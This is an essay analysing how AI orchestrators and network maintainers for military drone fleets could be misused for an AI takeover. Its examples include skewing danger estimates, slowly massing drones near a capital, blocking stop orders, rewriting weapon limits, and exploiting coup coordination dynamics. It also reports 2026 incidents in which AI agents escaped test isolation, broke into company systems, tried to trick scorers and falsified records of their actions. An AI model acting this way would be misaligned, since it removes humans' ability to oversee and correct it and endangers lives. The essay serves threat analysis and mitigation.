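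Matching drones to tasks is what mathematicians call an assignment problem. Suppose drones A, B and C have to cover the two bridges and a road, and the orchestrator minimizes total flying time. The table gives the minutes each drone needs to reach each place.

| Drone | West bridge | East bridge | Road |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 8 | 7 |

There are six ways to give each drone one task. The quickest takes 18 minutes in total and sends A to the east bridge, B to the west bridge and C to the road. Drone A is closer to the west bridge, but any plan that sends it there takes at least 22 minutes, because the other two then have farther to fly. An operator who watched only drone A might think its assignment was a mistake.

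Now suppose a patrol reports a machine gun on A's route to the east bridge, and the orchestrator treats the danger as equal to five extra minutes. The 18-minute plan now counts as 23 minutes, so the orchestrator switches to the 22-minute plan. It sends A to the west bridge, B to the road and C to the east bridge, so one report has changed all three drones' tasks. If the enemy then shoots down B, the orchestrator has two drones for three tasks and must leave one of the three places uncovered.

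Estimates of danger and importance come largely from the orchestrator. An AI that wanted a drone in a certain place could get it there by adding a few minutes to one estimate, without disobeying any order. A reviewer who checked the plan against the estimates would find that it was the best one.

If an orchestrator sets tasks for 2,000 drones every half hour, it makes 96,000 assignments a day, and a person would need 133 hours to check them at five seconds each. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when it helped launch the contest, said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. With 2,000 drones, the human can understand only a summary, which the orchestrator will probably write.

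### One planner or a swarm

Drones can also coordinate without any machine holding an overall plan. In a swarm, each drone follows local rules, such as staying 200 metres from its neighbours and flying towards ground that none of them has filmed recently. Together they cover both bridges. Hepworth and colleagues describe a similar range in human organisations, from centralised command, where one person or a few people hold the right to decide, to decentralised command, where that right is spread more widely. Most real forces mix the two.

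A misaligned central planner can move all 2,000 drones by changing their assignments. In a swarm without a central planner, a misaligned program in one drone can mostly disturb only the drones around it. But somebody still sets the swarm's boundaries and writes its rules, and anyone who can change those for every drone can misdirect the whole swarm. The swarm is also harder to stop than centrally directed drones, because the order has to reach each drone or spread from one to the next.

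An army may well combine central and local control, with an orchestrator assigning each unit an area and the unit's drones working out the rest among themselves. The orchestrator then couldn't choose each drone's path, but it could still send a hundred drones to the wrong valley, and most misuse wouldn't require more precision than that.

The Pentagon's contest is mainly about directing mixed drone fleets centrally. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes one operator directing many kinds of uncrewed vehicle through a single program. Swarms are less mature, and in March TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* described true military swarming as largely unproven in combat.

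### What continuing direction adds

An orchestrator can start a movement of hundreds of drones at a time it chooses, whereas an adviser has to wait for a question and a drone with standing engagement authority has to wait for a target to enter its strip. The captain's instruction to guard the bridges lasts 21 nights, whereas her permission to fire lasted one night.

The orchestrator also has a legitimate reason to move forces. Suppose the imaginary army keeps its 20 units of 100 drones each along a border, and every third night the orchestrator moves one unit to the area around the capital. It moves one because fog has closed the unit's airstrip, another because the depot near the capital has spare rotors, and another to protect a bridge on the ring road. After 18 days, it has moved six units. Their single-shot drones could make 600 attacks, the number needed in the earlier example to disable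 the loyal forces close enough to respond.

Each of the six moves would look sensible to the officer who read about it. An officer who marked all six on a map might be alarmed, but an army buys an orchestrator to gather drones where they will be useful. Donovan said he wanted to overwhelm adversaries "at a time and place of our choosing".

The drones around the capital are still only parked there. Whether they give the AI any force depends on who can make them fire.

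### The 2,000 drones with and without human release

One orchestrator directs all 2,000 drones, so N is 2,000 in the formula for F, the number of attacks against the deployers' wishes. Each drone has time to use its one shot, so F depends on a, the share of drones that carry out an unsanctioned attack.

If a person must release every weapon, the drones fly wherever the orchestrator sends them but do not attack on its order. The share a is therefore 0, and so is F. This assumes that the orchestrator can't imitate the operator's release command and that operators refuse bad attacks. If the orchestrator showed 20 operators a false picture and each released one weapon a minute, they would make 600 attacks in half an hour. Somebody would probably notice much sooner that the burning vehicles belonged to their own side, so human release would at least slow an attack down.

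If all 20 units also hold standing engagement authority, the drones no longer wait for an operator. With every drone acting, a is 1 and F rises to 2,000.

| Arrangement | Drones the AI can move or withhold | Highest F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adviser only | 0 | 0 |
| Standing authority in two units, no orchestrator | 0 | 200 |
| Orchestrator, a person releases every weapon | 2,000 | 0 |
| Orchestrator, standing authority in two units | 2,000 | 200 |
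| Orchestrator, standing authority in all 20 units | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The figure of 2,000 is a worst case. As with standing authority on its own, the AI could turn all the drones on loyal forces only if the permitted areas include those forces or if it can edit the areas itself. An army could allow such edits by accident. Every task an orchestrator sends already includes a place and a time, so a programmer might store the limits on attack only in the task.

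### Leverage without a shot

An orchestrator with an F of zero can still make its army lose. Suppose 300 enemy vehicles approach the western bridge and each takes two attacks to disable, so the army needs 600 drones within range. The orchestrator has left only 400 there, with the rest charging or too far away. Those 400 disable 200 vehicles and the other 100 get across, even though the operators released every weapon correctly.

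Such a failure is hard to trace to a motive. If a drone was charging when the tanks arrived, investigators would find only a log entry with a plausible reason, and they would find the same entry if an honest planner had made a bad forecast. They would know that something was badly wrong if the drone had struck its own headquarters.

A misaligned AI wouldn't gain much from a lost bridge unless the enemy's success somehow helped it. It could gain more from its owners' dependence on it. Suppose 20 operators supervise the 2,000 drones through the orchestrator, and each could fly four by hand. If they switch the orchestrator off, 80 drones keep flying and 1,920 sit idle. A commander under attack might keep an orchestrator she distrusts, even if it never threatens her, because switching it off would immediately deprive her of 96 per cent of her drones.

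Dependence also reduces R, the number of attacks needed to hold off the forces that still obey humans. If the army retires half of its 300 crewed vehicles because drones now do their work, R falls from 600 to 300. An AI with all 2,000 drones would then need 15 per cent of them to act, instead of 30 per cent.

Misplaced drones could also draw people into a fight they did not choose. A hundred armed drones beside a ceasefire line look like the start of an attack, and the other side may fire first. If it did, the orchestrator would have helped cause a war even though humans controlled every weapon on the orchestrator's side.

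This leverage shrinks if people can still do the work. An army that regularly practises running its drones without the orchestrator loses less by switching it off, though the army gives up some efficiency to keep the extra operators trained.

### Fuel, jamming and suspicious crews

Small drones don't fly far. One that travels at 60 kilometres an hour for 40 minutes covers 40 kilometres, so a unit on a border 200 kilometres from the capital needs at least five flights to get there, with a fresh battery before each. A convoy of lorries could carry the drones instead, but either way the orchestrator needs many people to help with the move.

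The US Army wants machines to do some of this work. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts* reports that the Army chose five companies to work on uncrewed ground vehicles that distribute supplies. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that the Army also aims to give a unit prototypes of self-driving heavy lorries by the middle of fiscal year 2027, around spring 2027. If an orchestrator could task the lorries as well as the drones, it would need fewer people to agree to a move, though crews would still have to load the lorries.

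Jamming also limits an orchestrator. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that operators lost control of radio-controlled models in heavy interference during a Pentagon contest for cheap attack drones. The winning drone trailed up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, which carries its control signal and video. An orchestrator could direct that drone only through the ground station at the other end of the cable, where an operator sits.

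Losing the link to a drone prevents an orchestrator from sending it new tasks, but it also prevents people from recalling it. The company NODA AI (2026) advertises an orchestrator whose missions continue according to the commander's intent when communications degrade. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is true, jamming might not stop a drone that had already been given a bad mission.

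Crews may notice odd movements. If each crew that receives a strange order has a 10 per cent chance of questioning it, the chance that at least one does is 47 per cent over six moves and 88 per cent over 20. A slow build-up is less alarming on any one night, but more people can question it. Their questions help only if they reach an officer who can see all the moves, and crews that ask through the orchestrator's own screen will get the orchestrator's explanation instead.

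Soldiers may also dislike taking directions from a machine. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed robots than in teams where the machine gave directions. An orchestrator that tells a crew which 40 drones to unload is directing people as well as drones. Similar reluctance might make real crews more alert, though it could fade after a few months of correct instructions.

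Units can also ignore tasks outside their own area. If 15 of the 20 units do so, the orchestrator can bring at most 500 drones to the capital, fewer than the 600 it needs. The rule doesn't stop the orchestrator from withholding orders, so a unit that refuses to leave its valley can still be left idle there.

### What exists in December 2026

The United States has not announced that any AI system continuously directs a large armed fleet. The clearest working example of persistent tasking is Machina, software that arranged thousands of observations a night by a worldwide network of telescopes. In 2023, ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms* described it as an operational prototype that the Space Force used to track more than 40,000 objects in space. Its work resembles the captain's problem, but with many more sensors and no weapons.

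Most of the armed drones that the Pentagon is buying in bulk have human operators. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one round of its contest, enough for 30 of the imaginary armies. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) says the largest order was for 14,000 drones from Neros. Neros's Archer drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected.

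Orders also far exceed deliveries. Tech Times reported in June that the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones in the contest's first phase. Companies had shipped about 3,000, and the Pentagon had formally accepted 1,040.

Orchestrators for such fleets are still being tested. The Pentagon opened its $100 million contest on 13 January, and DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) described it as a six-month competition. It was still running on 19 November, when the department announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish the results when the contest ended. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload. The contest has several increasingly difficult rounds, and the best companies can move directly to contracts for large-scale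 use.

NODA AI announced in August that the Pentagon had awarded it $100 million to expand use of its orchestrator across the armed forces. The company says its software works with platforms from undersea vehicles to high-altitude aircraft, including LUCAS, an American strike drone. The announcement doesn't establish how many units use the software or how much it may do without human approval.

Drones from different makers don't readily work together, a problem that orchestrators are meant to solve. According to Defense One (2026), giving commanders a way to direct such mixed groups is a larger challenge than buying the drones. The Air Force is working on a related problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted ones. It owns a common software architecture so that one company's autonomy software can fly another company's aircraft. ASDNews' *Air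 Force Validates Open Architecture, Expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft Ecosystem* (2026) reports semi-autonomous test flights of a General Atomics aircraft using RTX Collins software and an Anduril aircraft using Shield AI software.

These flights test software that flies an aircraft, which is a smaller job than assigning missions to a fleet. But the common architecture lets the Air Force change tactics across the fleet more quickly, according to an official cited by ExecutiveGov, so a bad change could spread just as quickly.

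KJZZ reports that the ten AI projects in the GAO's October review perform tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. An orchestrator could use all of these functions, but a project that performs one of them does not direct a fleet. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

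The Navy's plans are at an earlier stage. According to GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the Navy intends to move from closely knit groups of traditional ships, aircraft and submarines to a hybrid fleet that includes robotic systems, but it still has leadership and organisational problems to solve.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Their 30 November memo set a deadline of 7 January to nominate the first commander, a four-star officer, and they planned to confer with Congress by the end of December. Each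 armed service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

In October the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that the command "remains a concept". The firm's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. But Vincent writes that a new command of this kind requires authorisation by statute. West and Strasiser say that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has.

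The reported plans for a new drone headquarters give officials the power to spend money, buy equipment and manage careers, but they don't give software permission to assign missions to the drones. A general confirmed by the Senate will command the headquarters. Its approved mission includes "persistent combat power", which describes forces that can keep fighting. The Pentagon could keep a human operator for every drone or hand thousands of them to an orchestrator, whether or not the headquarters opens.

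The project could still lead to persistent tasking through what it buys. In a letter of 19 October reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that commanders in each region should be able to build their own mix of systems. The more manufacturers' systems a mix includes, the more a commander needs software that can direct all of them. If each region chose a different orchestrator, a misaligned one could misdirect only the drones in its own region. A single product for every region would be cheaper and easier to train on, but it would let one AI misdirect far more drones.

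Greenberg Traurig reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles, resupply boats and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028. An orchestrator that could task all of these would control supplies and heavy weapons as well as small drones. The Army has so far not announced a plan to combine them this way.

### Human command and machine control

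Hepworth and colleagues argue that humans should keep command while machines take over much of the control. They think constant human control of each machine is impractical in war, because it relies on radio links that the enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Instead, they would extend mission command to machines, so that a commander states her intent and leaves the details to the machines.

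In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden one. She tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when she hears about it partway through.

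This works out well because the vehicle's objective matches the commander's. A vehicle that waited at the tree for permission might have let the soldier die. But the 5 per cent limit did not constrain the vehicle once it had judged that the mission came first. A misaligned orchestrator could use the same freedom for its own ends by scheduling a movement through an area with poor reception, acting while nobody could answer, and sending a reasonable explanation afterwards.

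Armies accept this risk with human officers because they know a good deal about them, and because an officer who abuses his freedom can be imprisoned. Hepworth and colleagues agree that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines. They replace it with confidence, which a commander gains through training, testing and certification. These are reasonable safeguards against a machine that might be incompetent, but much weaker ones against a machine that behaves well until it has enough drones to attempt a takeover.

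They also give an example of how people might misread a machine. A supply vehicle keeps following a platoon's sergeant because a quirk in how the designers rewarded its behaviour makes it favour the most familiar signal, but the soldiers assume that it has bonded with him. The vehicle is harmless, but officers could just as easily mistake an orchestrator's good record for loyalty.

A commander also would not always see how the machine had interpreted her order. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that a machine could divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. If she asked the first machine to repeat her intent, it might do so perfectly even though the drones had received instructions three steps removed from her order. Testers could compare her order with the final instructions, but they would need records of every step.

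Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to do more than state their intent to a machine. Designers should also build in constraints and preferences, and armies should certify the range of behaviour in which the machine may act. They conclude that machines can work to a commander's intent, a question an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker had answered with both yes and no. Their evidence is the story of the wounded soldier, which shows how the arrangement would work if the machine behaves as its designers hoped, but not what would happen if it doesn't.

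Stated intent can guide a system that shares the commander's aims, but it can't by itself constrain one with other aims, because the system has to interpret the statement. To constrain such a system, an army needs limits enforced by something other than the orchestrator. The drones' own software could refuse to arm near the capital, and depots could require a second officer's approval before more than 200 armed drones gather in one place. Both limits would sometimes be inconvenient, and in an invasion they could lead to deaths.

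An army can reduce that drawback by choosing which limits the orchestrator may relax. It can let the orchestrator decide routes, delays and battery reserves, because a mistake there loses a few drones. The army should keep firm limits on where drones may attack, who releases their weapons and how many may gather in one place. Those limits hold only while the orchestrator can't edit them, which depends on whether its credentials give it access to anything beyond the fleet it directs.

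## Network-wide command access

The AI system that carries messages and distributes software for the captain's brigade would probably maintain the rest of the computer network too, resetting accounts and repairing servers. For that it would need credentials that work almost everywhere, including on the servers that carry orders and on the drones themselves. The brigade's lawyers may still not regard it as part of a weapon, since no order authorizes it to direct a drone.

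Human administrators have long had this kind of access. A sergeant who runs an email server can often read a general's email, although she has no command authority. Armies tolerate this because they vet her, her colleagues can see much of what she does, and she can work on only a few machines in a shift. An AI maintainer could work on every machine in the brigade at once.

Outsiders can also break in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists political subversion, backdoors, insiders and cyberattack as ways to take over an automated military. It says a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a force that other kinds of attack could only disable. A misaligned AI that already maintained the network would not need to break in.

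Network-wide access combines four powers: reading the shared picture of the battlefield, issuing orders, altering or blocking other people's orders, and changing the software or limits on platforms. An AI can hold any one of these without the others, but one that maintains the network is likely to hold all four.

### Reading the shared picture

A system with read-only access cannot move a drone, so N and F in the formula stay at zero. It could still learn where the reserves are, which officers are on duty and which depots are short of batteries. An AI with some other means of using force could use that information to choose a time when resistance would be weakest.

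Read access tends to grow because each new connection makes a system a little more useful. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that handles classified notes for an intelligence agency. An analyst with clearance for secret material asks it to summarise 11 handwritten pages from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. A good assistant would leave those lines out of the summary and suggest markings for a person to confirm, because guessing the markings itself might show the analyst top-secret material. Although this work is clerical, the assistant can reach the unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

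Pistillo and colleagues would take away the assistant's permission to edit the notes or to summarise unmarked lines, since it needs neither to answer correctly. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a system only the powers its task requires. The restriction has to be enforced, because if the agency merely told the assistant not to use the unmarked lines, a misaligned assistant could use them anyway.

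### Issuing orders

An AI that can issue orders can direct every platform that accepts them, including platforms outside the fleet it was installed to serve. It can also give orders to people. Armies protect themselves against false orders partly by authenticating them. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the text of the order, and the receiver's computer checks that the code matches. If someone changes "hold" to "fire" on the way, the check fails.

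Authentication establishes which key signed an order and that nobody has altered the text since, but not that a human decided to send it. If a brigade's AI drafts and signs a colonel's routine orders, an order she has never seen will pass the check as easily as one she wrote.

Recipients can also refuse an authentic order because it is unlawful, as a lieutenant might if told to shell a hospital. Short of refusing, they can phone back for confirmation, ask for the order in writing, or delay until it is too late to act. An AI that sent strange orders to people would have to get past all these checks in many units at once.

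### Altering and blocking orders

Authentication protects well against altered orders but poorly against missing ones, because a recipient can't check an order that never arrives. If the captain hears nothing from brigade for an hour, she will probably assume that brigade has nothing to tell her. Delaying an order can do as much harm as blocking it. A stop order that arrives after 40 minutes is still authentic, but a drone that needs five minutes for its attack will already have finished.

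The network carries reports up as well as orders down. An AI that can hold back reports can keep the colonel from learning that anything is wrong. This can lengthen every part of T, from noticing the first unsanctioned attack to getting the stop order through.

If the radios fail, a colonel can still send orders by messenger to human troops, but not to a drone in flight. For example, he can send a lieutenant by motorcycle to a company 15 kilometres away. The lieutenant may arrive within half an hour with a spoken order that the company commander will obey.

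### Changing software and limits

The brigade's maintainer also installs the software that runs on each drone, so it can change any limit that exists only in that software, such as the boundary of an engagement zone or the need for an operator's release. A limit that would stop an orchestrator, which can only assign missions, may therefore not stop the maintainer. The maintainer could even change how a drone responds to a stop order, so that the drone receives the order but does not stop.

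*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines the civilian version of this danger. It considers what could happen if millions of cars, drones and household robots used artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Because many robots share the same software, a single weakness could let an attacker send malicious instructions to all of them, and AGI would let the robots carry out those instructions without detailed direction. An attacker, whether a hostile state or a misaligned AI, might then be "one software update or hack away" from using the robots against the people they serve. In one scenario, a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach puts a million people at risk and disrupts a third of American container shipping.

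RAND argues that this may become possible but does not estimate how likely it is. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and they expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings. They also leave out robots that an enemy state might build for war. An army's own drones are fewer and better guarded than the robots in the study, but many already carry weapons, so an attacker would not have to find explosives for them.

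One of RAND's suggested rules would ban AGI from building or downloading the software that controls robots unless a person directly authorises and supervises it. That rule would apply to the brigade's maintainer. Another would allow updates only by cable, at authorised stations, while the robot is at rest. If an update takes ten minutes per drone, 20 technicians would need nearly 17 hours to update the imaginary army's 2,000 drones. An AI could no longer change them all in an instant, and the technicians would have time to notice something odd. But technicians will normally install whatever file the network supplies, so somebody who doesn't rely on the AI would still have to check the file during those hours.

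### How soldiers decide whom to obey

Human refusal has long been a protection against coups. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) contrasts this with two older views, one that treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and one that treats it as a kind of election, in which officers choose the side they agree with. Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had lived through several coups, and most told him that their own politics had little to do with their choice. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive, so they tried to guess what everyone else would do.

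A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose an officer values winning with the government at 2, winning with the plotters at 1, and being on the losing side at 0. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, joining it is worth q and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − q). He should join whenever q is above two thirds, even though he values winning with the government twice as much. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that Singh uses a game of this type, in which each player most wants to end up on the same side as the other.

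Plotters can therefore win by raising q, whatever officers think of their cause. This is why they seize radio stations early and announce that they have already won. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior generals together and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each general concludes that the others support it.

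In the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the same process worked against the plotters. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, and other senior officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, and the army obeyed an order to send tanks into Moscow. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, held out in the parliament building with far less force. According to Orbach, Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that soldiers would disobey them and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

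Other accounts put more weight on the soldiers. *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* (Sebestyen, 2026) attributes the failure to the army's refusal to fire on protesters. Seventeen Moments' *The August Coup* also reports that soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on the demonstrators or disperse them. These accounts can be reconciled. Several commanders had privately promised Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to storm the parliament, but the defence minister never gave that order because he expected bloodshed. On either reading, the coup failed because the people who held the weapons might refuse orders to use them.

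Singh's theory has weaknesses. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied part of the city, and some undecided officers began to lean towards them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to crush the revolt, and support for it collapsed. The Strategy Bridge adds that the Ghanaian plotters of 1967 controlled the message and still failed, because loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

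During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, rebels captured the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. An AI that controlled a military network would face the same difficulty, because soldiers could still get news from their phones and families. It could probably confuse loyal units for some hours, but keeping them isolated for a week would be much harder.

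### Drones as recipients

Uncertainty about which side would win paralysed the Soviet plotters. Anyone whose weapons are machines avoids this uncertainty, because all 2,000 drones will carry out an order that passes their checks.

| Check on an order | Soldier | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | Checks the code and can phone back | Checks the code |
| Is it lawful? | Judges the order and the circumstances | Applies whatever rules its software contains |
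| Will others obey? | Guesses, and may wait to find out | Acts regardless |
| Can a software update remove the check? | No, though someone can deceive or threaten the soldier | Yes, if the check is in software that the network can update |

Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same, which makes it very hard for a president to use them in a coup. He worries that an automated army would remove this obstacle. He also thinks plotters would win with only 10 per cent of that army secretly loyal to them if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

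Davidson's figures are about human plotters, but they fit a misaligned AI even better. An AI with access to the network needs the machines to obey but needs people only to hesitate, which it can bring about by delaying orders, withholding reports and letting each unit believe that the others have accepted the situation. A fully human army would refuse many of the AI's orders, while a fully automated one would have no people for it to confuse. The most dangerous army may be a mixed one, in which the drones obey quickly and the people who could stop them wait for instructions.

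Military machines can have locks that work somewhat like a soldier's refusal, such as one that prevents weapons from arming near the capital. In one respect such a lock is better than a soldier, who might give in to threats or flattery, or join a coup that seems to be winning. But the lock fails if the network can rewrite it, so it is only useful if kept in hardware or in software that the maintainer can't reach.

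An army could also put a general AI model in the drone and train it to refuse unlawful orders, so that the drone could judge circumstances that no fixed rule covers. The model's refusals would depend on its alignment, though, and recent evidence about how AI agents respond to one another's instructions is discouraging. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on another company's systems. It reasoned that it shouldn't and paused. Another agent with no authority over it then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Some also ignored requests from their peers to pause.

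### The 2,000 drones with a compromised network

Suppose an AI sends an unsanctioned attack order to the imaginary army's 2,000 single-shot drones and blocks the stop order, raising T from 30 minutes to three hours. F stays at 2,000 unless people rearm the drones. If each drone carried ten shots, the same delay would raise F from 12,000 to 20,000.

Blocking the stop order helps the AI against an army that reacts very fast. An army that could cut off its drones after two minutes would hold F to about 800, but it would lose that advantage if the order didn't get through. The crews who rearm the drones also receive their instructions over the network, so a routine-looking order to reload could add another 2,000 attacks unless someone phoned the crews first to warn them.

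F starts at zero if an operator must release each weapon. If an AI can change the drones' software, F is certain to stay at zero only if the release depends on a physical part that no update can alter.

The AI gains most from a larger N and a smaller R. If two neighbouring fleets, each with 2,000 drones, use the same order format and accept the same credentials, N rises to 6,000. Suppose also that the 300 crewed vehicles and aircraft close enough to respond belong to ten companies of 30, and that false or missing orders keep six of those companies in barracks. The other four have 120 vehicles and aircraft, so at two attacks each, R falls from 600 to 240.

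| Situation | Highest F | R | Share of drones needed to match R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One fleet, network working normally | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| AI blocks the stop order | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Six companies stay in barracks | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Two more fleets accept the AI's orders | 6,000 | 600 | 10% |
| More fleets, and six companies in barracks | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |

The last row favors the AI by assuming that all three fleets are within reach of the loyal companies. Even so, the table helps explain why an army should worry about a maintainer that has never directed a drone. An orchestrator for one fleet can use only that fleet, and the loyal companies still get their orders. A maintainer with network access can use other people's weapons and hold back the response at the same time.

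### What AI agents did in 2026

All of this assumes that an AI would use access nobody meant it to have. In 2026, several companies and one government institute found that their AI agents had done this during tests.

The largest case came to light in July. OpenAI was testing agents on difficult cybersecurity problems, with some safeguards reduced, in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents got round the isolation and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about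 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

One system the agents took over was an internal service that supplies software packages to other machines, a job similar to the brigade maintainer's. Nobody had given them authority over it. Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Greenblatt reports deliberately false outputs in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. Those he describes were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original records.

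OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. The first message from one agent to others dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. The people who handled an outage in early July didn't know its significance. Their repairs accidentally cleared the message board, which the agents had rebuilt by 8 July. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. This delay is evidence of how long agents could prepare on a network before the people in charge of it understood what they were doing. It isn't an estimate of T for armed drones, because people notice an explosion sooner than a stray file.

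The agents' aims were modest compared with the access they had. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Greenblatt found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and according to OpenAI their efforts did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest, which suggests that they were not trying to stay in power.

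In OpenAI's account, some agents stopped thinking about their own problems and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. A misaligned AI with large ambitions would also want them. So agents may acquire the means of a takeover while pursuing something trivial, but this doesn't show that they would attempt one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a smaller incident in August. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

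Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't break out of anything. In the most serious case, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a piece of public software to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) adds that AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

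Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, about one in 47,000, in which a Claude model had reached a real organisation's systems, according to Help Net Security. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The oldest model recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

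In August OpenAI announced tighter controls because of the July incident and the capabilities of Astra, a model it was then preparing. OpenAI says they include more isolated test environments, less internet access and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. The company also quarantined the model that had driven the attack and delayed some training runs. Isolation can help even when a model doesn't stay within the limits of its task.

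None of these incidents is evidence that AI agents can reach a military command network. They involved research computers, public software projects and commercial sites. The testers had often weakened safeguards on purpose, and they had given the agents problems that rewarded breaking into systems. METR and Redwood didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went, so their findings can't be used to predict how a better-defended network would fare.

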